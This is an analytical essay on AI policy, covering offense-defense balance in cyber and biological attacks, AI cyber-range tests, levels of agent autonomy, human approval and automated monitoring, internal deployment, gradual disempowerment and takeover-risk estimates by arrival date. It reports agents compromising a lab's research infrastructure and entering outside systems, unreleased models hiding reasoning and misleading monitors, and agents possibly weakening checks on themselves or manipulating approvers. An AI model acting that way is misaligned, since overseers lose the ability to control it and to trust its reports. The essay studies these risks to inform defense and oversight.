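This pattern doesn't hold for every kind of attack. It requires, among other things, that a defender who spends enough can cover every point an attacker might use. Missile defense probably doesn't meet that condition, because a ship can't surround itself with interceptors without them getting in each other's way. If so, adding more missiles on both sides would keep favoring the attacker.

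Garfinkel and Dafoe name attacks with pathogens as a case to study but don't analyze it. The condition looks much harder to meet for pathogens than for software. A program has a finite number of flaws, and a company can send the same fix to every copy in a day. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured, and given to people one at a time, and it may do nothing against the next pathogen. Clean indoor air and good masks come closer to full coverage because they work against many airborne diseases, including new ones.

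Attackers also face different obstacles in cyber and biology. A hacker can retry a failed attack within minutes, but someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Biological attacks are therefore harder to start, but they are also harder to stop. A government that relied on the general claim that "AI favors attack" would miss this difference and might buy the wrong defenses.

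Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is less worried about both domains and describes a familiar argument in which one person fears that AI will help anyone make bioweapons and another plans to ask an AI for a vaccine. Tabarrok relies partly on death rates in conflict, which show no clear long-run trend. But as *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out, deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. Nuclear missiles have never killed anyone in war, yet no country can reliably stop a large attack with them.

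### What the 2026 tests found

The best recent evidence is about cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to fully compromise a small, weakly defended range, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

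The test had limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results apply more to a stolen or unprotected model than to the public version. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and no people or AI systems responded to the attack. The lack of a response may matter most, since a security team would have had about 15 hours to notice a typical run. However, Zorz notes that bigger budgets or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results.

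A second evaluator, Irregular, also found a large jump between models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. AISI estimated in February that the 80% time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since beaten that trend.

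These results show that attacks are becoming cheap, but they don't establish who has the advantage, because AISI didn't measure what an owner would have to spend to stop the $168 attack. Real attackers also lag behind the tests. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a security researcher's view that AI was, for the time being, helping people find flaws more than exploit them. AI agents have entered real systems during developers' own tests, but as of October nobody had publicly documented a criminal or state campaign on that scale.

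### How much has AI sped up defenders?

AI has made defenders much faster at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the first weeks of a program that gave about 50 organizations responsible for important software access to Mythos Preview before any public release. The organizations found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and several reported finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

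Repairs are much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number and objected that outsiders couldn't check the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). In its own report, Anthropic explained that most of the usual 90-day repair period was still to come and that its count probably missed some patches, but it also accepted that maintainers were overloaded. Companies repairing their own code did better, using another Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

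The difference between finding and fixing matters a lot in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Suppose instead that it stops being useful only when the defender fixes it, and that defenders fix a share f of what they find. If each side finds x of the ten flaws, the attacker can expect to have

x × (10 − fx)/10

usable flaws. This number keeps rising all the way to x = 10 unless f is above one half. At the open-source rate of 75 out of 530, or 14%, the attacker would end up with 8.6 usable flaws instead of none. Better search tools would then never start to favor the defender, however good they became.

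Users also have to install the fix. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organizations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). That figure uses data from February 2026 and may have changed. According to Anthropic, writing a patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average. If the 87 days start when the patch comes out, cutting the writing time from 14 days to one would shorten the whole process only from 101 days to 88.

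### Exposure: time to repair minus time to exploit

A simple measure of the danger is

exposure = time to repair − time to exploit,

with both times counted from the day a flaw becomes public. If the result is negative, the owner has fixed the flaw before attackers can use it.

*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests a time to exploit of seven days. The 87 days from Moody's comes from a different set of data, but rough numbers are enough for this example.

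| Case | Days to repair | Days to exploit | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 87 | 7 | 80 |
| Attackers become seven times faster | 87 | 1 | 86 |
| Both sides become ten times faster | 8.7 | 0.7 | 8 |
| The owner repairs within five days | 5 | 7 | None |
| Attackers start 60 days before the flaw is public | 87 | −60 | 147 |

Faster attacks on public flaws add at most a week to the baseline, because attackers are already so far ahead of repairs. The owner can gain far more by repairing sooner. However, attackers who find flaws before anyone else can add months.

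Exposure depends on how fast attackers and defenders act, so the calendar year matters only if it helps predict those speeds. A company with the baseline numbers is exposed for 80 days per flaw in both 2027 and 2035, while a company that repairs within five days is safe from these attacks in either year. Misestimating repair time by a month changes the calculated exposure by a month, whereas an eight-year error in the forecast date does not change it by itself.

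Exposure has to be compared with how long an attack takes. If both sides become ten times faster, eight days of exposure is still enough time for about twelve attacks the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, even though it looks like a big improvement.

### Flaws in cryptography

Repairs take far longer when the flaw is in mathematics that much of the internet relies on. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. No patch can correct the mathematics, so users have to move to different methods, such as the post-quantum standards published by the US standards agency NIST. Those standards are designed to withstand quantum computers, and the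 weaknesses don't affect them.

The companies restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They also brought forward the move of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

The time to exploit is then the time until someone hostile finds the same weaknesses. Suppose, for illustration, that the companies found them in September 2026 and that a rival developer is seven months behind, the average Chinese lag since 2023. The rival could find them in April 2027, when some of the two companies' systems might not have moved yet. The real gap may be longer, because the American models were unreleased. But most other organizations will probably move later than the companies that made the discovery. And if the weaknesses affect encryption, moving won't protect messages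 that a spy has already recorded.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both companies have an interest in continuing the research, but they found weaknesses within months of each other, so it would be unwise to assume nobody else will.

### Advice that changes with the balance

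**Releasing model weights** gives attackers and defenders the same tool, and the release can't be undone. It is useful where owners repair flaws before attackers can exploit them, because it helps organizations that can't get or afford the best closed models, but it mainly adds attackers where flaws stay unpatched for long. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months in 2025, although it cautions that this may not predict how soon they will match the latest jumps. The median repair takes 87 days, so if a new closed model finds a flaw and open-weight models catch up in four months (about 120 days), the median organization has about a month to spare. Half of repairs take longer, and even the median repair would have no margin if the lag fell below three months.

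The domains also conflict because a developer can't release a model's hacking skills while withholding its knowledge of biology if both are in the same file. Unless the dangerous knowledge can be reliably removed, the developer has to base the release decision on the domain where defense is weakest.

**Giving defenders early access** is most useful when attack is ahead and repairs are quick enough to use the head start. In the ten-flaw example, suppose the side with the new model finds eight flaws and the other side finds two. The attacker can expect 6.4 usable flaws if it has the model, but only 0.4 if the defender has it and fixes what it finds. Where defense is already well ahead, keeping the model from everyone else gains little and deprives ordinary users of it. Where repairs take years, as in cryptography, a head start of a few months isn't enough, and the money should go into speeding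 up the repairs.

**Hardening infrastructure** helps much more when it is nearly complete. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare it to building a wall along a border, where covering the whole border is much more than twice as good as covering half. France's Maginot Line didn't extend along the Belgian border, and Germany exploited that gap in 1940. When attackers can search a network for gaps at $168 a run, closing half of them may achieve very little. Owners should close nearly all the gaps if they can, and otherwise put more of the money into detecting intruders, limiting their access and restoring systems afterwards. AISI's test isn't evidence against this approach, because nobody was responding to the attack.

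**Relying on deterrence** makes the most sense when neither side can protect itself, since a country with strong defenses has less need to threaten anyone. Even then, Jervis warns, each side's weapons must be able to survive a first strike, or both sides will be tempted to attack before they lose them. Cold War planners could protect missiles by putting them on submarines, but a country whose AI-driven sabotage tools run in a few large data centers has no equivalent, so a crisis could give its rival a strong reason to strike those data centers first.

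The harm also depends on how large the attacker's advantage is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that countries are worst off when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterring attacks then takes heavy spending on arms and the wars that still happen are large. With a bigger advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. This offers little reassurance about attacks with pathogens, because an epidemic doesn't end when one side surrenders.

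Protecting data centers against theft also makes them harder to sabotage, which weakens the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend as a deterrent. A government has to decide whether it worries more about a thief copying its model or a rival building a better one undisturbed. Deterrence won't help much against small groups that have downloaded a capable model, because the victim may never find out whom to punish.

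## How does the degree of autonomy given to AI systems change the right strategy?

A small group that downloads a capable model also decides how much the model may do without asking. A bank running the same model could require a person to approve each command, giving that person a chance to stop the model before it did damage.

### Five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as a design choice, separate from its ability and its tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unsupervised all day and do little harm. An agent with many powerful tools can still have low autonomy if it has to keep consulting its user.

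Their scale has five levels, named after the user's role. Here is how it would apply to a coding agent that has to fix an online shop's habit of charging some customers twice:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests code on request | Finds the fault and plans the repair |
| 2 | Collaborator | Writes tests while the engineer works on the payment code | Shares the planning and can take over the agent's part |
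| 3 | Consultant | Plans and writes the repair, asking which design the engineer prefers | Gives feedback without editing the code |
| 4 | Approver | Does all the work, but asks before changing the live shop | Supplies passwords and approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Repairs the live shop and refunds customers without asking | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The same model could work at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues put the commercial coding agent Devin at level 4. Such scales have a long history. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. It also recommends stricter controls as autonomy rises.

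A level 4 agent isn't necessarily much safer than a level 5 agent. If the engineer clicks "approve" on everything, the agent is effectively operating at level 5. Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent with aims of its own could take advantage of a bored user by gradually getting them to approve riskier actions.

One proposal for measuring autonomy is to run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then add user involvement until it reaches a pass mark. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. This seems to measure the wrong thing, because an agent that can do everything alone would score 5, the highest level, even if its owner never lets it act alone. Permission settings and logs are better evidence of how much autonomy an agent has been given.

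### How much autonomy agents have now

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Half of the agent's turns, measured from when it started working to when it stopped, lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience.

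The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic therefore thinks that growing trust and more ambitious projects explain part of the increase, and that models could already handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, autonomy could rise quickly without a new model, because users only need to change a setting, and a forecast of AI capabilities wouldn't predict that rise.

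AI companies are also delegating more of their own research. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from better task selection.

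Delegating a task to an agent can save time even if the agent fails more than half the time. Suppose checking the agent's work takes a sixth as long as doing the task by hand, and the researcher has to redo every failed task from scratch. At a 23% success rate, a three-hour task then takes an average of 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, which saves about 11 minutes. At 46%, it saves about 53 minutes. Delegating a six-hour task would have wasted an average of 13 minutes at March's success rate and saved over an hour at October's.

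Researchers can't watch all this work closely. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, so a researcher who did nothing but watch them in an eight-hour day could spend about ten minutes on each hour of agent work. Harder tasks often still needed steering. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention.

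Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. That share rose from under 1% in February to about 26% in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a human supervises. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it is better for following the trend at Anthropic than for comparing companies.

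### Can people approve everything?

The simplest safeguard is to have a person approve every action. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for coding agents' permission requests. Users may be careless, or 93% of the requests may have been fine. An employer could test this by adding some harmful requests and counting how many people refuse them.

The software developer Simon Willison thinks constant prompts wear people down and won't make them behave safely. He prefers Claude Code's "auto mode," where software screens the actions instead, but notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases under discussion.

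A more reliable agent can even cause more harm if people trust it too much. If an agent takes n actions a day, a share h of them are harmful, and the user stops a share c of the harmful ones, the expected number of harmful actions that get through is

n × h × (1 − c).

Suppose an early agent takes 100 actions a day, 1% of them are harmful, and an attentive user stops 90% of the harmful ones. One harmful action gets through every ten days. The agent's successor takes 10,000 actions a day, and only 0.1% of them are harmful, but the user now trusts it and stops only 20% of the harmful ones, so eight get through every day.

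Anthropic, which sells an agent that such laws would slow down, argues against requiring approval for every action because experienced users tend to monitor the agent and step in when necessary. Experienced users interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. But the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The interruptions are therefore weak evidence that users would catch a dangerous action.

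Still, having people approve every decision would be very expensive at the scale of an AI company. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August. If a person spent one minute on each, the company would need over 100,000 full-time reviewers.

A narrower rule of reviewing only irreversible actions looks much more practical. In Anthropic's earlier sample of about a million actions by customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share applied inside the company, reviewing them would take about 830 people. That is still a lot, and someone would have to identify the irreversible actions correctly, which Feng and colleagues expect to be difficult.

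Anthropic relies mostly on automated monitoring instead. According to IT之家, one system checks actions before they happen and blocked about 0.002% of them in August, or more than 20,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. People review only about 50 of those, so human oversight is limited by how well the software selects them.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah increases an AI's autonomy according to how many cases it has handled. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

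The state's earlier pilot, run with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew existing prescriptions and sets a pass mark for each stage. DevStyler reports that a physician must review the first 250 requests before they go to the pharmacy, and the physician and the AI must agree more than 98% of the time, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians review the next 1,000 requests after they go to the pharmacy, and the two must agree 99% of the time before the program moves to monthly samples.

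Such rules work well for common mistakes but can miss rare ones. If an AI makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing even one in the first 500 is about 5%. Checking 500 patients may be enough for an AI that prescribes acne cream, but it would be a poor way to decide whether an AI can prescribe chemotherapy alone.

Counting cases also doesn't account for how long harm takes to appear. Nolla's AI would reach its 500th patient after 50 days if it saw ten patients a day, but at 1,000 a day it would take only half a day, before anyone could report a rash. A regulator could fix this by also requiring a minimum time at each stage. The rule would then depend partly on elapsed time, but still not on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive.

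The pilots also raise a legal problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. DevStyler reports that the renewal prescriptions still carry a licensed physician's name. Once the program reaches the sampling stage, that physician may never have looked at the prescription.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can give a model a great deal of autonomy without releasing it. METR argued in January 2025 that AI can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing a model just before release isn't enough. Employees may already have used it for months inside the company, where it could do the most harm. An agent working on AI research may have access to the training code, the monitoring software and the weights of other models. If it has permission to change them, it could weaken the checks on itself or on its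 successor.

This is already a practical problem. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training environments. It also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its agents had entered real outside systems during tests.

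*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources described unreleased models that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

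OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how representative they are, but Anthropic accepts the main point about internal use in its reply.

Keeping a model internal helps against some dangers. Criminals can't use it unless they steal it, and rivals can't study its answers to train their own. But it doesn't protect the company from its own agents. It would also leave one or two companies with much better AI than anyone else, including the organizations that have to defend against the next model, and outsiders would know less about what was happening.

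Limits on internal use can also shift work to other models. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure environments because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power going to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI tracked fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of what Astra-class models lost. This could reduce risk if the other models are less dangerous, but restricting a single model would do little to help a government slow AI research.

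### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI agent breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental progress in AI could permanently ruin humanity's prospects by eroding human influence over the economy, culture and government.

The argument is that companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to give people some of what they want. As AI takes over the work, companies and governments depend on people less. Competition makes it hard to limit automation, because a company that keeps humans in every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. These effects can also reinforce each other, since companies that profit from AI can lobby for more automation, while people who no longer earn wages or pay much tax have less power to object.

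Planning by date doesn't work well for a gradual loss of human influence, because there may be no single advance to put a date on. A book about AI policy can be too late for the arrival of AGI, but it's harder to say when it would be too late for a gradual loss. A planner can still forecast rates, such as how soon AI will lead half of a company's work, but the level of autonomy is more informative than the date. If every office in a government moved from level 2 to level 4, officials would still sign everything, but AI systems would choose what reached their desks.

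Other accounts disagree about whether a decisive event would come at the end. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one version in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In another, widespread use of AI pushes people out of work until they can't afford basic necessities. Making each model safer wouldn't prevent those job losses, so much of the protection would have to come from how society adopts AI and supports people who lose their income.

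The main objection comes from *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one from Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, new governments and much stricter laws long before people became powerless. It could also shrink the markets that pay for AI. Kulveit and colleagues need to explain why such reactions would fail or come too late, and competition between countries is probably their best explanation.

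Another objection is that AI systems that do what people want could warn them and help them organize. That seems right if most people have access to such systems, but it doesn't solve the coordination problem. A business owner may understand where automation is leading and still automate because competitors will. One could also object that shareholders and officials would remain legally in charge, so humans as a whole wouldn't lose power. The danger would then be a small group ruling over everyone else, which calls for many of the same measures.

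The argument is a good reason to track how much people delegate and to keep delegation reversible, though none of this gives a probability for gradual disempowerment. Feng and colleagues suggest that level 2 agents could leave some tasks to the user so that people keep their skills. If a hospital's AI failed, doctors who had kept making some diagnoses themselves could take over, but they might not be able to if they hadn't made one in ten years.

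### Measures that depend on the level

| Measure | User directs or shares the work (levels 1–2) | Agent leads, user advises or approves (levels 3–4) | Agent acts alone (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rules | Mostly unnecessary, since the user makes the key decisions | Required for irreversible actions | Replaced by fixed limits and automatic blocking |
| Liability | Mainly the user, except for defects | Shared, depending on what the user could reasonably check | Mainly the companies that built the agent and let it run |
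| Incident reporting | Users can report what they saw | Reports need the record of approvals and refusals | Reports need automatic logs and outside reviewers |
| Limits on internal use | Ordinary access controls | No changes to training or monitoring systems without review | Isolated environments only |

Liability should follow control because the person who controls an agent can best prevent harm. If a law made the user liable at every level, companies could sell level 5 agents and leave customers to pay for mistakes they could not stop. If it always made the developer liable, a user directing a level 1 agent would have less reason to be careful.

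These rules need a way to establish an agent's level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, issued by a government agency or other third party, that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. That makes sense for a medical product that changes twice a year, but an AI company that changes its internal agents every week would need either a very fast certifier or one based inside the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan for independent evaluators to work inside the company, verify its safety practices and report incidents.

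Other measures are necessary at every level. Developers have to test what a model can do even if its agents will always ask permission, since a user with bad intentions would approve the harmful steps. Every agent should have access only to the tools and files it needs, because a user can make a serious mistake even at level 1. Companies also have to protect a model's weights even if they run it only at level 1, because a thief could ignore their permission settings and immediately run the stolen copy at level 5.

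## How much does the configuration depend on the arrival date?

The number of rivals who might steal a model, the cost of stopping them and the freedom they would give the stolen copy will probably all change between 2027 and 2035. A date forecast can therefore help a planner guess the configuration.

In the data-center example, hardening was worth 7 units with two frontier actors and −2 with twelve, whether AI arrived in 2030 or 2040. If a planner puts the chance of two actors at 50% for 2030 and 20% for 2040, and otherwise expects twelve, hardening is worth an average of 2.5 units for 2030 and −0.2 for 2040. The planner should therefore harden only for the 2030 arrival, because the date changes the likely number of actors even though it doesn't change the payoff for a given number.

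### Three dates and their configurations

In January 2026, the research group Forethought described the likely situation if AI companies fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably American, but maybe a new company or a government project; China has a substantial chance | The United States and China about equally likely |
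| Takeoff | Rapid, driven mostly by software | Probably slower | Probably slower again, perhaps with a long period of human-level AI labor |
| AI in the economy | Limited outside software | Has had a decade to spread | Deeply integrated |
| Preparation | A rich AI safety field with little time to spend its money; no binding international agreements | Governments and companies have had time to get used to AI | Twenty more years of research and growth |

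Forethought expects a slower takeoff at later dates because AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip production. Software improves fastest, and companies will probably automate that work first. If better software is enough to cause rapid progress, AI arrives early and takes off fast. If progress also depends on building factories, AI arrives later and takes off more slowly. China may then have an edge, because it may be better at expanding industrial production quickly.

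Some advice depends on the date for two reasons. Forethought thinks that building up AI safety research in China is more valuable if AI arrives late, partly because the work takes years and partly because China is more likely to matter by then. The first reason is about lead time and the second is about the configuration. For someone who became convinced that China would take the lead by 2028, only the second reason would still apply.

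### How good the future would be

Forethought's main subject is leverage, and it questions the kind of extra weight that Levin gives to early years. Supporters of that weight also point to a higher risk of AI takeover if AI comes early. Forethought adds that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well:

value of reducing takeover risk = reduction in risk × value of a future without takeover.

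For work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, the formula is

value of improving the future = improvement × chance of avoiding takeover.

Mia and Will, who wrote the study, separately estimated the value of a future without takeover. They treated this value as the chance of a nearly ideal outcome and calculated it by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability is conditional on the world having avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above it. "Extreme concentration of power" means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources.

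| Mia's estimate / Will's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No serious failure in working out values or trading between them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
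| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

Mia is far more optimistic than Will, but both rate 2035 highest. By their figures, a future without takeover is worth 29–54% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and 58–93% more than if it comes in 2045. (Mia's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would reduce the 93% to about 75%.) Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

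Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet that bar. It doubts that funders do, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so short a time. A slower takeoff would also give funders a chance to pay for many human-level AI researchers. Forethought concludes that work against takeover has the highest leverage when AI is two to ten years away, with direct work at the short end and funding at the long end. Work on improving the future has the highest leverage when AI is more than ten years away, because the world is then more likely to avoid takeover.

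Leverage doesn't account for how likely each date is. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November forecasts should put most of their effort into early arrival unless the leverage of later dates is many times higher, and these estimates don't come close to that.

Forethought presents the study as a rough research note. Mia describes the numbers in three of the four rows as guesses without a clear explanation, and Will is particularly unsure about the row on working out values. Both had expected later dates to look better. They now think that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 first. They think the numbers matter less than the point that planners should take the value of the future into account at all.

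Mia and Will attribute the lower value of early arrival mainly to extreme concentration of power. But between 2027 and 2035, that row of the table improves by only 5% for Mia and 8% for Will, while the row on values improves by 14% and 22%. This is partly because both also count milder concentration of power, such as rule by 100 people, in the row on values.

### Holding the leader fixed

To estimate the risk of extreme concentration of power, Mia multiplies each country's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage by the risk if that country gains it, then adds the results. For 2027, that is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237, or about 24%.

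| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The United States gains one | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of extreme concentration if China does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Risk of extreme concentration if the United States does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| Total risk | 24% | 21% | 27% |

This calculation assumes no risk if neither country gains the advantage. Mia's own total for 2045 is slightly lower, at 25%.

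The total risk changes little with the arrival date because two large effects nearly cancel out. If the chances of each country gaining the advantage stayed at their 2027 values, the total would fall from 24% to 11% by 2045. If the risk under each country stayed at its 2027 value instead, the total would rise to 33%.

If China gains the advantage, the risk is 50% at every date. If the United States does, the risk falls from 22% to 7% as the arrival date gets later. Mia attributes that drop to a slower takeoff, which gives some protection against coups, and to a better-prepared world.

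A planner could describe both of those causes without naming a year, so a full enough description of the configuration might make the date unnecessary. But nobody can measure a takeoff's speed before it starts, and until then the arrival date is one of the few pieces of evidence about its speed.

Will also puts the risk at 50% under China and 10–20% under the United States. If the country that wins the race is the one that gains any decisive advantage, Will's totals imply an American risk of about 21% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 16% in 2045. The two authors would then agree that waiting until 2035 helps, but disagree about whether to expect any benefit from waiting longer.

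The ranking of dates also depends heavily on the 50% figure for China, which Mia gives as a rough value. If the true figure were below about 41%, the total risk would be highest in 2027 instead of 2045. A planner who wants to know which date is most dangerous might learn more from studying how power would work in a victorious China than from another date forecast.

Even a perfect forecast of the arrival date would leave a lot of doubt about who leads. On Mia's numbers, if the three dates were equally likely, someone who always guessed that the United States would gain the advantage would be right 58% of the time. Knowing the date would raise that to only 63%, because the best guess would change only for 2045.

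### A later arrival in a different world

Mia's numbers describe trends, but a later date also leaves more time for surprises. In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Toby Ord compares an arrival in 2028 with one in 2035. In 2028, the United States would probably have the same president as now, and the main companies and technologies would be familiar. Ord would bet that such an early arrival happened because a company recklessly let AI improve itself. If so, the early date would be evidence that the developer was careless, but it would not have caused the carelessness.

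By 2035, a stock-market crash might have wiped out today's leading companies, and double-digit unemployment might have changed what voters will accept. People who warn about AI might have lost influence because so many years had passed without the transformation they predicted. Nine years before Ord wrote the essay, there were no large language models.

Ord therefore recommends being less keen on plans tailored to today's world, and more open to plans that wouldn't work in it. Someone preparing for 2028 can reasonably plan to persuade the current heads of three companies. The same plan would be riskier for 2035, because those people may no longer be in charge.

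Export controls show how the date can reverse the case for a policy. Ord thinks that by 2035, American limits on chip sales may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own industry. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent noted that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under license, while they built up their own supply. But he also thought they were "probably many years behind." Bessent was defending the controls, so he had a reason to say this. If he is right, the controls would still slow China before an arrival in 2028, and Ord's worry would apply mainly to later dates.

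### The time between AGI and far stronger AI

Two planners can agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 and still expect very different configurations in 2029. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that differing expectations about what follows AGI are now the main source of disagreement about AI risk. A decade ago, people argued over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century away. Today, many people who aren't very worried about AI risk also expect AGI within ten years, but they think it will change the physical world slowly.

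Cotra suggests measuring a takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in one calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists.

In a fast takeoff, AI takes months to improve its own software until it is vastly superhuman, then a few more months or less to produce technology that would have taken humans centuries. In a slow takeoff, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and everything else it runs on, so the transformation takes years. Cotra suspects that most skeptics expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will only speed up research modestly or keep it from slowing down.

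This rate determines how much a lead is worth. If Chinese models still trail by their average of seven months when AI automates science, the leader's technological head start by the time the follower catches up to the same point would be:

| Years of progress per calendar year | Head start after seven months |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 years |
| 10 | 5.8 years |
| 200 | 117 years |

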